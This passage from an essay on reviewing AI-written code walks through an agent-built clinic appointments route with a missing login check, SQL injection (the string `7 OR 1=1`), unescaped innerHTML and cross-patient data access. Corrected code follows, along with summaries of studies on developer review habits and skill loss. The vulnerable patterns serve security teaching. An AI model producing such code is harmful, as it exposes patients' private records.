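        " AND starts_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP ORDER BY starts_at"
    )
    return jsonify([dict(row) for row in rows])
```

The page that displays the result contains this line:

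```js
item.innerHTML = appointment.reason;
```

When a patient opens the page, the page sends that patient's number in its request, and the route returns the right appointments. The manager tests the page as a made-up patient and is satisfied.

**Routes.** The site's other private routes have the line `@login_required` above the function, and this one doesn't. Anyone on the internet can use it.

**Outside input.** The patient number goes from the web address straight into the database command, so sending `7 OR 1=1` returns every upcoming appointment at every clinic. The reason for the visit is also outside input, because a patient typed it. It passes through the database and this route unchanged, and `innerHTML` displays it without escaping.

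Suppose the reviewer repairs those three flaws and stops. The route now requires a login, passes the number to the database safely and displays the reason as plain text. It looks professional, but Anna can still log in, change `patient_id=7` to `patient_id=8` and read Ben's appointments, because the route checks that she is logged in but not that the appointments are hers.

**Schema and access rules.** The `appointments` table has a `staff_notes` column. Because `SELECT *` fetches every column, the route sends the receptionists' notes to the patient's browser, where they are visible in the developer tools but not on the page. The table also has no row-level security, so the conditions in this one query are the only protection.

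Searching for `TODO` finds the leftover comment, which explains how the security hole arose and how to fix it. The agent wrote the route before the site had a login, and nobody went back to it.

A person checking generated code needs to be able to state rules that should always hold and test them. For example, a clinic manager writes, "A patient sees every appointment that is still to come or under way, and no cancelled ones." To test the boundary, the manager books a visit for 10:30 and opens the page at 10:31. The visit has disappeared because the query compares the current time with the start of the visit instead of the end. A patient who was running late might conclude that the clinic had lost the booking. The page also still lists a cancelled visit.

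A reviewer needs to check what depends on a route before restricting it. In the drawing, arrows lead to this route from the patient's own list and from a staff page where receptionists look up patients. If the reviewer restricts the route to the logged-in patient, the staff page goes blank. If a manager then asks the agent to fix the blank page, the agent may reopen the original hole. Staff therefore need a separate route with its own access rule.

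The corrected version has two routes:

```python
@app.get("/api/my-appointments")
@login_required
def my_appointments():
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, clinic_id, starts_at, ends_at, reason"
        " FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = ?"
        " AND ends_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP AND NOT cancelled"
        " ORDER BY starts_at",
        (current_user.patient_id,),
    )
    return jsonify([dict(row) for row in rows])

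@app.get("/api/staff/appointments/<int:patient_id>")
@login_required
def appointments_for_staff(patient_id):
    if current_user.role != "receptionist":
        abort(403)
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, starts_at, ends_at, reason, staff_notes"
        " FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = ? AND clinic_id = ?"
        " AND ends_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP AND NOT cancelled"
        " ORDER BY starts_at",
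        (patient_id, current_user.clinic_id),
    )
    return jsonify([dict(row) for row in rows])
```

On both pages, the display line becomes `item.textContent = appointment.reason;`, which shows the text exactly as the patient typed it.

The patient's route no longer accepts a number from the visitor, so Anna has none to change. The staff route does accept one, but it returns a 403 ("forbidden") error to anyone who isn't a receptionist and shows receptionists only the appointments at their own clinic. The reviewer should repeat the account test with two patients and with receptionists from two clinics.

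This version still assumes that each login belongs to one patient. A parent who books for two children with one email address would see one child's visits at most. Supporting these families requires another table that links logins to patients. Row-level security would also be a sensible second barrier, but this server connects to the database with the same account for everybody, so it would first have to identify the user to the database for each request.

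Without reading any code, the manager could have found the vanishing 10:30 visit, the cancelled visit and the to-do note. With the route's address, the manager could also have found that the route works without a login and that Anna can read Ben's appointments. The page doesn't display the staff notes, but the manager might have seen them in the developer tools. Finding the unsafe query, seeing that the staff page depends on the route and choosing the right repair required a programmer.

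### How closely professionals check

Many experienced programmers check their agents' work closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All 13 had at least three years of professional experience.

They gave the agents only a few steps at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the typical prompt in the study covered about two steps. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. They read the changed lines, ran the program or its tests, and either corrected the code by hand or told the agent what to correct. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well.

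All nine who reviewed everything were working in their own field. Three others were doing unfamiliar tasks, and they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour without necessarily reading the code. One of them, who was building a login system, checked it through its screens. So these professionals read less of the code when they were least likely to notice a mistake from the screen alone. With only 13 people, that pattern may be chance, but every coding task is unfamiliar to the clinic manager.

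The professionals in the study were probably at their most careful, since they knew researchers were watching. The study also didn't measure how many flaws they caught. The observations date from the second half of 2025, and some programmers, including Willison, have since stopped reading every line as the agents improved.

Surveys and project records suggest that a lot of AI code gets less attention. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report. Only 48% said they always verify AI code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust it.

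*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that hardly changed from early 2024 to mid-2026.

But by June 2026, the number of human comments per changed line had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output almost tripled. The code may have improved, or automatic reviewers may now make the routine comments, but the fall for code without traces of AI suggests that reviewers are also short of time.

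*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests got no review. Reviewing AI code also seems to take longer than reviewing human code. The same paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. A third of security leaders still rely on manual review before launch, according to a survey by the security vendor Salt Security in TechRadar's *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety*.

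### Whether reviewers find the flaws

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the appointments route. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then had 14 of them use an AI agent on a realistic task that did not mention security. Engineers could build a route that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up people's files when they uploaded at the same time.

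Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security flaw that the task had not pointed out. One was building the profile route and saw immediately that the agent's code took the user's ID from the request instead of from the login, so anyone could edit anyone's profile. Six people had chosen or attempted that task, and she was the only one to raise a flaw the task hadn't mentioned. The other engineer finished the upload repair and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It named attacks that flood a server with traffic, which he admitted he hadn't considered.

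A manager could ask the same question, but asking it does not replace the seven checks. When Deng and colleagues had agents review their own changes, the original flaws came back almost as often as before.

Hardly any of the 14 engineers in this study mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had talked about it minutes earlier (the paper's counts vary between none and two). Years of experience did not predict who would notice a flaw. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and the habit of asking about it mattered instead. But 14 people are too few to rule out an effect of experience, and Jost and colleagues' larger trial found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The stakes in the smaller study were also low, and one engineer who accepted the agent's work said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his real job.

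Spending more time on code doesn't necessarily mean checking it better. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

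Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex. But their eye movements, which get shorter when people read closely and longer when they skim, stayed the same length, so the label made them take longer but not read more closely. The study did not measure how many faults they found, so it can't show whether the extra time helped.

Fourteen of the 32 also used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Using the prompt is a sensible way to see whether the agent did what it was asked, but on the clinics' site it would miss the main problem, because the manager's prompt asked for a list of upcoming appointments and didn't mention other patients. A reviewer also has to check the code against the standing rules.

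### Does relying on AI weaken the skill?

People learn to find bugs largely by making them and tracking them down. If an agent writes the code and fixes the bugs, a beginner may never get that practice and may later be unable to check the agent's code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic on this question. They gave 52 programmers, each with more than a year of Python experience, two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. The library was new to all of them. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

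The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was largest for questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors) and smallest for questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and solved them alone.

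How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had one. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
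| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked about the code. Two people are too few for the 86% to mean much by itself. People also chose their own patterns, so those who asked questions may have learned more because they were more curious. But vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, in which the builder pastes in error messages until the errors stop, resembles the slowest and lowest-scoring pattern.

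InfoQ (2026) reports the criticism that the experiment measures how people learn an unfamiliar library, not how AI affects programmers in general. That is correct, and Anthropic similarly contrasts the result with its earlier finding that AI greatly speeds up work people already know how to do. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they remembered months later. Neither limitation should reassure beginners much, because nearly everything is new to them.

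In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested the skill of repair directly. Seventy-eight students and recent graduates of coding courses had 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing university courses. One group worked by hand, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. A third used the same AI but had to explain each piece of generated code in their own words before adding it, and another AI model judged the explanations.

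The researcher then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each program. On a slow connection, the screen showed a course as added, but the course vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| Group | Score for the working program | Time to build | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 |
| AI, no restrictions | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 |
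| AI, with explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 |

The unrestricted group produced the best programs but was by far the worst at repairing them. Requiring participants to explain the code added about 16 minutes and preserved most of their ability to repair it. The six participants in the unrestricted group who succeeded had asked for explanations unprompted, about four times each on average, while those who failed had hardly asked for any.

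The experiment may overstate how much explaining the code helped, because the tool's standard question asked how the code handled changes to the program's data, and the planted fault was in that part. The people who had worked by hand also had less complete programs, which may have been easier to search. A vibe coder would normally still have an AI to help with the repair. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people who accept code without explaining it don't understand it than that their programs will stay broken.

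Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI was faster but shallower than learning from documentation and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, and their remaining questions were about project conventions, business rules and architecture. This change could be useful, because an agent can't settle those matters from the code alone.

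### Evidence that AI can help people learn

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners changed existing programs without AI. Those who had earlier practised with an AI code generator scored 66% for correctness, against 58% for those who had practised without one. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that practising with AI had harmed their ability to change code themselves.

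Professionals also report learning from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described taking on work that was previously beyond their reach. These are self-reports by employees of a company that sells AI coding tools. The study also warns that AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers' own judgement has to keep up. A programmer who uses AI to build a login page in an unfamiliar language is in much the same position as the professionals in Huang's study who stopped reading the code.

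These studies suggest that AI harms the skill when it replaces the effort of understanding and may help when it supports that effort. But they mostly involve beginners and short tasks, and the experiments used models that are now old. None of them follows people for several years to see whether those who learned with agents can review code as well as those who learned without them.

### What teachers and employers propose

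Teachers are trying to get students to read the code again, because modern models solve most beginners' exercises correctly and students learn that they don't need to check. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course at the University of Auckland in which students wrote prompts for five exercises. If the generated code passed the hidden tests, the system had the AI model insert a small, realistic bug before the student saw it. Rewording the prompt usually produced another bug, so students generally had to repair the code themselves.

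The study covered 2,636 sessions by 917 students. After a planted bug, students more often edited the code directly and more often succeeded on the next attempt. When the prompt had caused the failure, they tended to clarify the request or add edge cases. Both are useful skills for a vibe coder. But the platform showed students which test had failed, and the clinic manager gets no such warning when a route returns the wrong patient's appointments. The study doesn't show whether students became better at finding faults without being alerted to them.

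Sankaranarayanan's required explanations follow the same idea, and anyone can copy them informally. Anthropic recommends the learning modes that some AI products now offer, which explain the code as they write it. UT Austin's *AI & Our Work* suggests that organisations train technical staff to ask whether they can explain what the generated code does and what they would do without the tool. (It bases this partly on a misreading of Anthropic's experiment. The people who asked only about concepts did well, but they neither scored highest nor finished first.)

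Employers' proposals mostly concern who may approve what. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that most organisations it evaluated allow vibe coding tools but very few have formally assessed the risks. *Vibe Coding Is Here to Stay, but Human Oversight Remains Critical* (The Letter Two, 2026) describes Unit 42's SHIELD framework, which keeps agents away from live systems and requires a person to review the security of any code for critical functions. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) recommends that companies build tests, permissions, activity logs and human approval into the harness, so that an agent can't skip them.

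*Epistemological Debt* (2026) distinguishes measures that build people's understanding from those that only limit the damage when they don't understand. Requiring explanations builds understanding, while keeping agents away from live systems limits damage. An approval rule can fall into either group. Approval is a real check if the reviewer understands the change, but it is mostly a formality if the reviewer misses flaws, as 12 engineers did in the Bappy study.

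The clinics can limit the damage by keeping real patients off the site until a programmer has done the checks that require reading code. The manager can do the other checks and ask the programmer to explain each repair. The manager would then be more likely to notice if a later fix for a blank staff page removed the protection.
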